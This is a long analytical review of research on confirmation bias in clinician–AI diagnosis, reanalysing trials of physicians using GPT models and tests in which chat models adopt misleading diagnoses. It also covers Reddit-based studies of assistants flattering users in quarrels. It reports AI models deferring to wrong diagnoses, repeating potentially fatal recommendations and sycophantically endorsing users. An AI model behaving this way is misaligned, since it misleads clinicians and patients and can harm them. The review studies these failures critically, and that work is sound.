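Most diagnostic errors come from how clinicians gather and weigh information rather than from gaps in their knowledge, according to research reviewed in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). Premature closure is the most common of these errors. The paper also cites a study in which 13% of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that supported their preliminary diagnosis, and these psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

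A colleague's agreement can also lead clinicians to keep a wrong diagnosis. Health Education England, a training body for the National Health Service, warns clinicians in its guidance against accepting AI output uncritically because it fits their intuition, even when there is reason to doubt the AI in that case.

### Estimating tumour cells twice

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation.

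The experts first judged the images without AI. Two weeks later they judged them again, and this time they also saw an AI's estimate, coloured dots on the cells it had counted, and an example of each cell type. The AI was a real cell-detection model that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown, and these images blurred before the time ran out.

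The main analysis covers 216 of the 560 judgments made with AI. In these, the final estimate was more than five percentage points off, and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. The researchers compared how far the expert had started from the AI with how far they finished from it:

final distance from AI = −0.72 + 0.61 × initial distance from AI

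The 0.61 had a standard error of 0.03. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.61 as a sign of confirmation bias, because experts who started closer to the AI also finished closer to it. The definitions printed in the paper would make the 0.61 negative, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the subtractions.

But people would produce the same pattern if they gave the AI equal weight whether or not it agreed with them. Suppose the true figure is 30%, an expert's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. Ignoring the small constant, the expert would move 39% of the way to the AI's estimate and finish at about 48%. If the AI's estimate were 50%, the expert would move the same 39% of the way and finish at about 44%. The final estimate is closer to the AI's in the second case only because the first estimate was closer. An expert who ignored the AI altogether would produce a coefficient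 of 1, which would look like an even stronger bias.

The pattern also held for accurate estimates. The coefficient was 0.52 when the final estimate was within five points of the truth, 0.64 when it was 5 to 12 points off, and 0.49 when it was more than 12 points off.

### Did the experts give agreeing advice more weight?

A constant weight could explain their first result, so Rosbach and colleagues ran a second analysis. They estimated how much the final judgment depended on the expert's first estimate and on the AI's, separately for cases where the two estimates were close and cases where they were far apart. They included only cases where the expert's first estimate and final judgment were both wrong by more than five points. In the close cases, the AI also had to be wrong in the same direction as the expert.

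| | Within 15 points of each other (78 cases) | More than 15 points apart (139 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Weight of AI's estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Average reliance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own, but the paper reports no test of the difference between the two AI weights. If we treat the groups as independent, the difference is 0.17, with a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.52. The interval is wide partly because the experts' and the AI's estimates are so similar in the close cases that a regression can hardly separate their effects.

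The experts may also have moved towards the AI without being influenced by it. Suppose a pathologist would usually judge an image to be about 50% tumour, but happens to say 40% the first time. The AI's estimate is 50%. Two weeks later she looks again and gives her usual answer of 50%. The analysis would count her as having fully adopted the AI's advice, even if she had not read it.

The reliance score has a similar weakness because it doesn't account for the direction in which the expert moved. It is the distance the expert moved, divided by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. A pathologist who moves from 40% to 35% when the AI says 50% scores 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25, despite moving away from the advice. In the close cases, a chance change of a few points can produce a high score.

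The difference in confidence is larger, at 0.63 points on a five-point scale, and it fits the earlier finding that nearby advice makes people surer. But the close and distant cases involved different mixes of images, and the experts may have felt surer about some images from the start. Although the experts also rated their confidence in the first round, the paper doesn't report how each expert's confidence in the same image changed after the AI agreed.

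### What time pressure changed

Hurried experts relied on the AI more, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected them to cling more to their first impressions. The average reliance score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63.

The coefficient from the first analysis fell from 0.65 without time pressure to 0.56 with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias became dominant. But a lower coefficient means that experts ended up closer to the AI for any given starting distance. They moved about 35% of the way toward the AI without time pressure and 44% with it. The weaker "confirmation effect" may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured differently.

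The change in the coefficient is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.22 if we treat the two sets of judgments as independent. To find out whether time pressure changes people's preference for agreement, the researchers would need to compare how much weight people give to advice close to their own judgment and advice far from it, with and without the countdown.

### Eleven physicians and ten infants

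In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals predicted whether each of ten infants would have recurrent ear infections, meaning four or more by the end of a 12-month study. The physicians had seven facts about each child, such as the number of earlier infections and whether the child was breastfed.

The physicians ranked the seven risk factors by importance and made their own predictions. They then saw the AI's predictions, and after that how heavily the AI had weighted each factor, and could change their answers each time. They described their reasoning aloud throughout. Rosenbacke deliberately used a set of cases in which the AI was right about only six of the ten children, but told the physicians to assume that the AI was validated and met national guidelines.

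| Correct predictions | Physician alone | After AI's prediction | After AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (66 cases) | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| AI wrong (44 cases) | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| All 110 cases | 55 | 58 | 63 |

The AI and its explanation led physicians to make 17 more correct predictions where the AI was right and nine fewer where it was wrong. This was a net gain of eight, or about 7 per 100 decisions. The physicians were still slightly less accurate than the AI, which got 66 of the 110 right.

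In 24 cases, the physician's initial prediction and the AI's were both wrong. Physicians changed none of these predictions after seeing that the AI agreed, and only one after seeing its explanation. When the AI contradicted a wrong prediction, physicians corrected nine of 31 after seeing its answer and nine more after seeing the explanation.

False confirmation seems to account for about half of the final errors in Rosenbacke's study, less than the roughly two-thirds of all errors that Rosenbacke attributes to it. Of the 47 errors that remained at the end, 33 (70%) matched the AI's answer. In ten of those 33 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and given it up after seeing the AI's prediction or explanation, which makes them false conflicts. The other 23 were the physicians' own mistakes from the start. The two-thirds figure probably includes some physicians whom the AI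 had first misled and whose new, wrong answer its explanation then supported.

The share also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If it had been wrong in only 10% of cases, and physicians had shared its errors at the same rate, there would have been about six initial false confirmations instead of 24.

### Nobody changed a right answer either

The physician and the AI agreed on 59 predictions, 35 right and 24 wrong, and no physician changed any of them when the AI's answer first appeared. The lack of revisions to the wrong answers is less alarming because the physicians kept their right answers too. They had given their first answers earlier in the same session and had no new facts about the child, so most of them might have given the same answers again without any AI.

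The sample is also too small to rule out a modest effect. If physicians working alone would have revised 10% of these 24 mistakes, and the AI's agreement made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no revisions. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because the 24 cases came from only four children and several predictions came from the same physician. In the melanoma study discussed earlier, which had weeks between readings, physicians abandoned about 13% of the mistakes they shared with the AI.

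The physicians' comments offer some evidence of premature closure. They compared the AI's weighting of the risk factors with their own when it disagreed with them, but seldom considered that it might be wrong when it agreed. The interviews can't show whether agreement made them reflect less or disagreement made them reflect more.

Rosenbacke also criticises proposals to use AI as a second opinion that requires no further action when it agrees with the doctor. In the ear-infection results, physicians were right in 50% of all cases and only slightly more often when the AI agreed with them, in 35 of 59 cases (59%). A hospital that took no further action on those 59 cases would have left 24 wrong diagnoses uncorrected.

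### When agreement is a good reason to trust the AI

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted a recommendation more when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

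Some preference for advice that agrees with one's own view is reasonable, though the researchers call this confirmation bias. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a clinician and an AI are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right in 49 of every 58 cases, or 84%. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. It therefore makes sense for the clinician to trust the AI's recommendation more when it matches hers. Trusting it that much would be a mistake if the two tend to make the same errors, as they may when they rely on the same misleading notes.

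Accepting a matching recommendation also requires no change of mind. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants in the psychology study reported how likely they were to accept the AI's recommendation. Someone who had already chosen a diagnosis could truthfully say she accepted the same one from the AI, even if it had not influenced her. The results are better evidence that clinicians resist contradiction than that agreement influences them. Bashkirova and Krpan see a benefit in this resistance because clinicians who resist can catch the AI's mistakes, but they can also reject its corrections.

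People may prefer an AI that makes the same kinds of mistakes they do. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI whose errors were human-like than with an equally accurate one whose errors were not. A hospital that chose its software by how often doctors accepted the advice could therefore end up with the system least able to correct their mistakes.

### Lung cancer and the second doctor

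*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* tested a model that predicts how patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. Twenty oncologists, ten of them lung-cancer specialists, each assessed ten patients. They predicted whether treatment would control the disease, meaning shrink the tumours or keep them stable, and how long the patient would live. They did this first without the model and then with its predictions and an explanation of each.

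The oncologists' accuracy in predicting disease control rose from 57% to 65%, a statistically significant increase. They correctly identified 87% of the patients who would benefit, up from 72%. But treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted success for everyone would also have been 65% accurate.

The published rates imply that the oncologists wrongly predicted success in about 50 of the 70 assessments of patients whose cancer progressed, and in about 53 with the model. The gain therefore came from predicting success more often. These totals include any predictions that doctors changed because of the model, so they don't show how many mistakes doctors kept when the model agreed with them.

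The researchers classified the final predictions into the same eight cases as the melanoma study. Overall, the oncologists followed 74.5% of correct suggestions. Specialists followed 72.2% of incorrect suggestions, and the other doctors followed 63.6%. The oncologists therefore seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. But if these rates include suggestions the doctor already agreed with, they overstate the model's influence.

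The study also shows how a shared AI can weaken second opinions. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each patient. Without the model, their agreement on disease control was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). With the model, it rose to 0.48. Some of this increase is welcome because accuracy also rose. But two doctors who have seen the same prediction no longer give independent opinions. If the prediction is wrong, the second doctor may repeat the first doctor's mistake and make the first doctor more confident in it.

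### Would they have changed their minds anyway?

Researchers would need a second reading without AI to find out whether the AI's agreement did any harm. Ideally, they would also randomise whether the AI agreed.

| Study | Second reading without AI? | Did researchers randomise agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour-cell estimates | No | No, the AI's real output determined it |
| Ear infections | No | No, it depended on each physician's first answer |
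| Mental-health cases | None reported | Not clearly: the AI was a mock system, but the main outcome was acceptance |
| Lung cancer | No | No, the model's real output determined it |

Randomisation matters because the mistakes that clinicians share with an AI are probably harder to correct than their other mistakes. Suppose half of clinicians' mistakes are slips, such as overlooking a number, and the other half come from misleading cases. On a second look, they would correct 40% of the slips but only 5% of the other mistakes. An AI that makes no slips but gets every misleading case wrong would agree only with the second kind of mistake. Clinicians would then keep 95% of the mistakes it agreed with, compared with 77.5% of all their mistakes, even if its agreement had no effect on them.

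Comparing that 95% with clinicians' overall record would make the AI's agreement look harmful when it wasn't, so the second reading without AI must cover the same cases. Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation came closer to a fair comparison, because it also counted the mistakes doctors shared with the AI when they couldn't see its suggestions.

The missing comparison may also make the AI look more helpful than it was. In the ear-infection study, physicians made eight more correct predictions after seeing the AI's advice than before. If a second look alone had corrected 10% of their 55 initial mistakes and left their right answers unchanged, they would have gained five or six without the AI. The AI would then account for only two or three of the eight.

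The studies may understate the harm because the clinicians worked from fixed information, such as an image, a written case or a list of risk factors, and could only reconsider what they had already seen. The doctor who suspects heartburn might not change her mind after rereading her notes, but a heart tracing could change it immediately. Premature closure does the most damage when it stops a clinician from ordering such a test. To measure this, researchers would have to let clinicians request further tests and record how often they did so after the AI agreed, compared with clinicians who had no AI.

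## Does the AI still find the right diagnosis after seeing the clinician's?

Unlike a program that reads only an X-ray, a chat model can adopt a doctor's mistake, because doctors often include their working diagnosis when they describe a case to it. In a randomised trial, a model's list of diagnoses overlapped far more with the doctor's when the model had received the doctor's list first, though doctors still scored better with the AI than without it. In tests without doctors, misleading clinical reasoning lowered the accuracy of most recent reasoning models by a few percentage points and that of one older model by about 30.

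### Before or after the doctor's own answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and criticise both.

Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered first, using resources such as Google and medical references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the AI's reply, and kept or revised what they had written.

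Two physicians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Their 19-point scale covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The percentages below are therefore shares of points, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
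| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

The trial's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, not from a separate group without AI. Some of their 7-point gain may therefore have come from looking at the case a second time.

The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (3.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

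### How far the AI's list moved

While supervising the sessions, one of the researchers noticed signs that the model was not analysing the cases independently. Everett and colleagues then compared 29 AI analyses from each group, covering two of the six cases, with the first answers of physicians who had worked alone.

The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases (3%) when it had not received the physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had. The share of cases in which their recommended next steps overlapped completely rose from 24% to 52%. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95% interval for the 45-point rise in shared diagnoses is about 25 to 64 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases.

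The instructions required the model to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the physician's answers were still in the conversation and could affect the reply.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in tests of GPT-4o that used the trial's data. The share of the model's lists that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once it had the clinician's reasoning.

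More overlap doesn't have to mean more mistakes. The AI listed five diagnoses and the physicians only three, so it could include all of theirs and add two others. Everett and colleagues don't report whether the shared diagnoses were right. They also took the AI's solo score only from the group in which it went first, so the trial can't show whether the AI's list got worse after it received the physician's. Grading the AI's lists from the other group would show this.

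The physicians scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps when they answered first, and this also has two possible explanations. The AI's advice may have been worse, or the physicians may have been reluctant to change answers they had already written down. Either would lower their scores, because the AI alone did better than they did. Even so, their scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in only 12.

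An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4. Physicians had a median score of 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but did not test, including poor prompting and physicians rejecting correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 may also have agreed with suspicions that physicians typed in, which would have made its advice worse than its score alone suggests.

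### When the model doesn't receive the first answer

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of difficult written cases. They could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group then saw a suggestion from GPT-5, which was set to reason at length, and could revise their answer once.

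GPT-5 apparently never received the doctors' answers, although the trial's full name describes its advice as "feedback". *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a suggestion that appeared once and that participants could not modify or request again. Bentegeac and colleagues call it "frozen". If GPT-5 made the same mistake as a doctor, that was therefore probably a coincidence, as in the imaging studies.

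| | Right diagnosis among up to three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The AI group more than doubled its accuracy after seeing the suggestions, but it had started well below the control group. Its members were somewhat less experienced, and people who know help is coming may put less effort into a first answer. The 20-point difference between the groups' final accuracy is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the AI group's 32-point rise.

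When the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, doctors corrected 85 of 178 answers (47.8%). Bentegeac and colleagues don't report how many wrong diagnoses the AI endorsed. From their percentages, we estimate that the AI group made roughly 270 evaluations and that the doctor's first answer was wrong in about 200 of them. GPT-5 was right in 178 of these, so both were wrong in about 20, though not always with the same diagnosis. This count is very rough, because we would expect a model with 77.1% accuracy to be wrong more often.

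The researchers also report that only one of 69 right first answers (1.5%) became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the AI group gave about 69 right first answers in total, so the 69 probably include many cases in which GPT-5 was right too. Doctors may therefore have given up right answers after wrong advice much more often than 1.5% of the time.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians received right and wrong advice from a model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers after right advice and kept 64.6% of their right answers after wrong advice. When a citation supported the advice, they corrected 77% of their wrong answers but kept only 35% of their right ones. Without such a citation, they corrected 34% and kept 92%. A model that agrees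 with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis might therefore be especially persuasive if it also cites a paper that seems to support the diagnosis.

### Giving models a misleading diagnosis

In the following tests, researchers wrote the clinician's side of the conversation or had another model play the patient. No clinicians took part, so the results show how the AI's advice changes but not what a doctor would do with it.

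Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first diagnosed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning. In one version, an expert's list of diagnoses included the right one. In the other, which the researchers called adversarial, the clinician's list left it out. In both versions, the researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis.

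| Model | Change in share of lists with the right diagnosis, after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning mode | −11.7 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning mode | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 and +0.2 |

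The average loss across all 21 configurations was 5.4 points. More reasoning helped GPT-5 and Qwen3 but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The misleading clinician also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both on their high settings. These figures include steps that a model would have recommended without the clinician's advice. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps hardly rose after it saw them, so the clinician probably caused few of its bad recommendations.

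An older comparison, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro incorrect outside opinions. Accuracy fell more when the opinions were worded assertively, and the paper recommends hedged wording.

Newer models do better, but they can still adopt a wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient kept insisting on a particular disease without adding any medical facts. After three rounds, models had adopted a wrong but plausible diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates can include switches from one wrong diagnosis to another, so they don't measure lost accuracy.

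Models also gave up their leading diagnosis without adopting the patient's. In conversations about plausible diagnoses, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time but switched to the patient's belief only 15.7% of the time. Expressing doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the ways patients argued for a specific one. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) would count both kinds of change as sycophancy, because its test treats any departure from a correct first diagnosis as a failure. The difference matters to a doctor who is wrong, because a third diagnosis at least shows her that the AI disagrees, while adopting hers hides the mistake.

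A correction can also be easy to miss. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to patients' questions that contained false assumptions. They looked at ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed the false assumption, and in three the correction took up 5% of the text or less. A test that checked only whether the correction appeared would pass all ten. The models also tended to discuss a disease that the patient had assumed, such as lymphoma, without first asking about other symptoms.

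### When the clinician's opinion is evidence

A doctor's diagnosis often carries information, so a model that ignored it would sometimes give worse advice. In the earlier example, the doctor suspects heartburn. Suppose a model reading only her notes gives heartburn a 30% chance and a heart attack 70%. Suppose also that, among patients with notes like these, doctors suspect heartburn in 80% of those who have it and 40% of those having a heart attack.

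If a clinician is twice as likely to diagnose heartburn when the patient has it as when the patient is having a heart attack, her diagnosis doubles the odds of heartburn from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises its probability from 30% to 46%. A model that moved this far would be treating her opinion as evidence. A model that moved to 90% would be treating her as 21 times as likely to diagnose heartburn when she is right as when she is wrong, which her record doesn't justify. Even at 46%, a heart attack is more likely than not, and the model should still recommend an electrocardiogram.

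Doctors may also deserve deference because they know things that aren't in their notes, such as how ill the patient looks. This reason mostly disappears in experiments with written cases, where the doctor and the model read the same information. The doctor's judgment can still help because the two make different mistakes. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues that gave models lists of possible diagnoses from doctors for 35 hospital cases. Lists pooled from several doctors consistently made the models more accurate, while a single doctor's list sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

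In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, seeing the expert's reasoning raised the share of the AI's lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, while misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points. At those rates, seeing a clinician's list would improve the AI's list if the clinician's included the right diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases.

But the gain comes when the clinician has already thought of the right diagnosis, and the loss comes when she needs the AI to suggest it. Suppose 100 clinicians each assess a patient, and 60 list the right diagnosis. Suppose also that the AI alone would list it in 75% of cases, whether or not the clinician had. The last column of this invented example uses the 48% acceptance rate from the nephrology trial.

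| | AI's list includes the right diagnosis | Of these, clinician had missed it | Clinician accepts the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI not told the clinician's view | 75 | 30 | 14 |
| AI told, typical loss (5 points) | 85 | 28 | 13 |
| AI told, loss like GPT-4o's (30 points) | 75 | 18 | 9 |

Both rows in which the AI is told the clinician's view include an assumed gain of 20 points when the clinician is right. In the last row, the AI is as accurate as before but corrects about a third fewer mistakes. The table leaves out one benefit, that the AI may help a clinician choose among the diagnoses she has listed. When given the expert's list, all 21 configurations put the right diagnosis first more often.

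### Telling evidence from deference

The models could have produced the difference between +20.4 and −5.4 by copying, without recognising good reasoning. A model that copied the clinician's list into its own would gain whenever that list contained the right diagnosis, and lose only when the copied items pushed out a right diagnosis it would otherwise have listed. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate better reasoning from copying.

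A fairer test would give the model a single suggested diagnosis, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with the wrong suggestions as plausible at first sight as the right ones. A model that weighs the suggestion against the case should adopt the right ones much more often, while a model that merely defers would adopt both at about the same rate.

Manoranjan and colleagues had some patients insist on a disease that doesn't exist. Such a belief carries no information about the patient's illness, so the AI has no good reason to adopt it. Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Claude Sonnet 5 did adopt plausible wrong diagnoses in 10.7%, so it seems to have given some weight, possibly too much, to how well the belief fitted the case.

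Researchers could also give the model the doctor's notes first, then any further observations, and finally her diagnosis. This would separate the effect of new facts on the model's answer from the effect of her opinion. Researchers could then compare the size of her opinion's effect with what her past accuracy justifies, as in the heartburn example.

A clinician's notes can still favor a diagnosis that the message doesn't state. A doctor who suspects heartburn may record mostly the findings that fit it, much as the doctors' questions in the primary-care simulation shaped the information the assistant received. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), adding misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis lowered models' final accuracy by up to 26.7 points, and the effect persisted after the models had received all the original evidence.

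### The trial that seems to be missing

No randomised trial seems to have set up a chat model to confirm clinicians' wrong working diagnoses. One of the closest is a registered trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians make an initial diagnosis for eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness, then see AI predictions, some of them intentionally misleading. The trial tests whether changing how the predictions are shown helps clinicians recover from the misleading ones. A misleading prediction will sometimes match a clinician's own mistake, but the trial's description doesn't mention choosing predictions to do this.

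Researchers could apply the randomised design described earlier to Everett and colleagues' trial, giving the model the first answers of only some physicians. How large the trial would need to be depends heavily on the model. In the invented example, physicians who missed the diagnosis would correct it in 36% of cases if the AI wasn't given their answer. That share would fall to about 22% if giving the AI their answer reduced its accuracy as much as it did for GPT-4o, and to about 34% if the reduction was typical.

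A trial would need about 150 missed diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, and about 6,000 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one. Both numbers would be higher if the calculation accounted for each physician assessing several cases. A trial that instructed the AI to confirm every wrong diagnosis could be much smaller, but it would measure the worst case rather than the effect of an ordinary assistant.

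## What if there is no agreed right answer?

When a question has no agreed right answer, researchers have to decide what counts as a mistake before they can find that an assistant confirmed one. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light eventually, through a test result or failed treatment, but nothing comparable settles a quarrel between friends, an opinion on the four-day week or the tone of an email.

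Suppose the designer delivers a logo a week late without warning. The client complains, and she thinks he is being unreasonable. Researchers might count her as wrong if most outsiders who read the story side with the client, or if she later comes to agree with him. They could also ask graders to score her reply to him, without telling the graders which assistant helped her write it.

| Standard | What it can show | Main weakness |
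|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other people | Whether outsiders blame the user | The majority can be mistaken and usually hears only one side |
| User's own later judgment | Whether the user regrets the decision | The advice may also affect how the user remembers the quarrel |
| Blind grading | Whether the result is better by a stated set of criteria | It suits drafts better than quarrels or opinions |

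Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on consensus, and Naveed and Fain used blind grading for emails. Neither team followed up to ask people whether they still agreed with their decisions.

### Quarrels that strangers had judged

For the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, using the top comment on each post as the verdict. They then asked 11 models for a verdict, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

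Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. The researchers picked four posts where the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or said they were in the wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of reply, using the arguments from the human comments for the disapproving ones. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

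In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own past with GPT-4o in an eight-turn chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how ratings on a 1-to-7 scale differed after approving replies, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
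| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

After a disapproving reply, people apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages about the imagined quarrels, compared with 50% after an approving reply.

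The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Cheng and colleagues describe the live-chat effects as a 25% increase in feeling right and a 10% decrease in willingness to repair. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale starting at 1. The increase in feeling right is about a sixth of the scale's full range.

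### An assistant that disapproved of everyone

None of the three experiments had a control group that used no AI. The published percentages imply that people in the live chat rated themselves about 5.2 after talking to the approving assistant and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. Without any advice, they might have rated themselves 5.2, in which case the approving assistant did no harm but failed to make them reconsider, or 4.2, in which case it caused the whole difference. The data can't show which is closer to the truth, because the researchers asked for these ratings only after the chat.

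Cheng and colleagues write that uncritical approval "may leave users worse off than if they had not sought advice at all". That is possible, but they did not test it. A follow-up, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), recruited 2,800 people for the same kind of live chat. All of them talked to a sycophantic assistant, so the claim can't be tested with this study either.

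The disapproving assistant in the live chat had instructions to find the user unjustified whatever had happened, so it was not candid in the sense used so far. Cheng and colleagues had also asked for quarrels in which reasonable arguments could support either side, and no outsiders had judged them. We therefore know that the assistants moved the two groups' views apart, but not which group ended up with the fairer view of the quarrel.

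The approving assistant was more realistic than the stern one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the approving assistant did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people feel more in the right after talking to an ordinary assistant than after talking to a stern one. The researchers did not include a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval.

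### Does the crowd decide who is right?

The top comment on a Reddit post may reflect what is popular on the forum or common American norms, rather than the right answer. Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with the top comment, so they may also have selected cases that were harder to judge than usual. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that comments from strangers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

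Support can also be the right response. Someone who blames herself for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. The measure of willingness to repair included the statement that the person should change certain aspects of themselves. If an assistant persuaded her that she didn't need to change, the experiment would count this as harm.

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect an AI to be a neutral outsider, and they found similar results with judgments from paid online workers. It is still unknown whether close friends would agree with the user more often than the strangers did.

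The crowd's verdict against a poster is also stronger evidence than it may seem, because readers heard only the poster's account, which probably favoured the poster.

Even if nobody can say who was right, one-sided advice leaves out things the user needs to consider. This is a better reply to the objection because it does not depend on the crowd. In the live chats, the approving assistant raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving one raised it much more often. If the client had to postpone a product launch because the logo was late, the designer should take this into account, even if she still decides that he overreacted.

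A supportive friend could tell her that she had been under a lot of pressure and also ask how the delay had affected the client. The experiments suggest that tone is separate from endorsement, since making the replies warmer and more human-like did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

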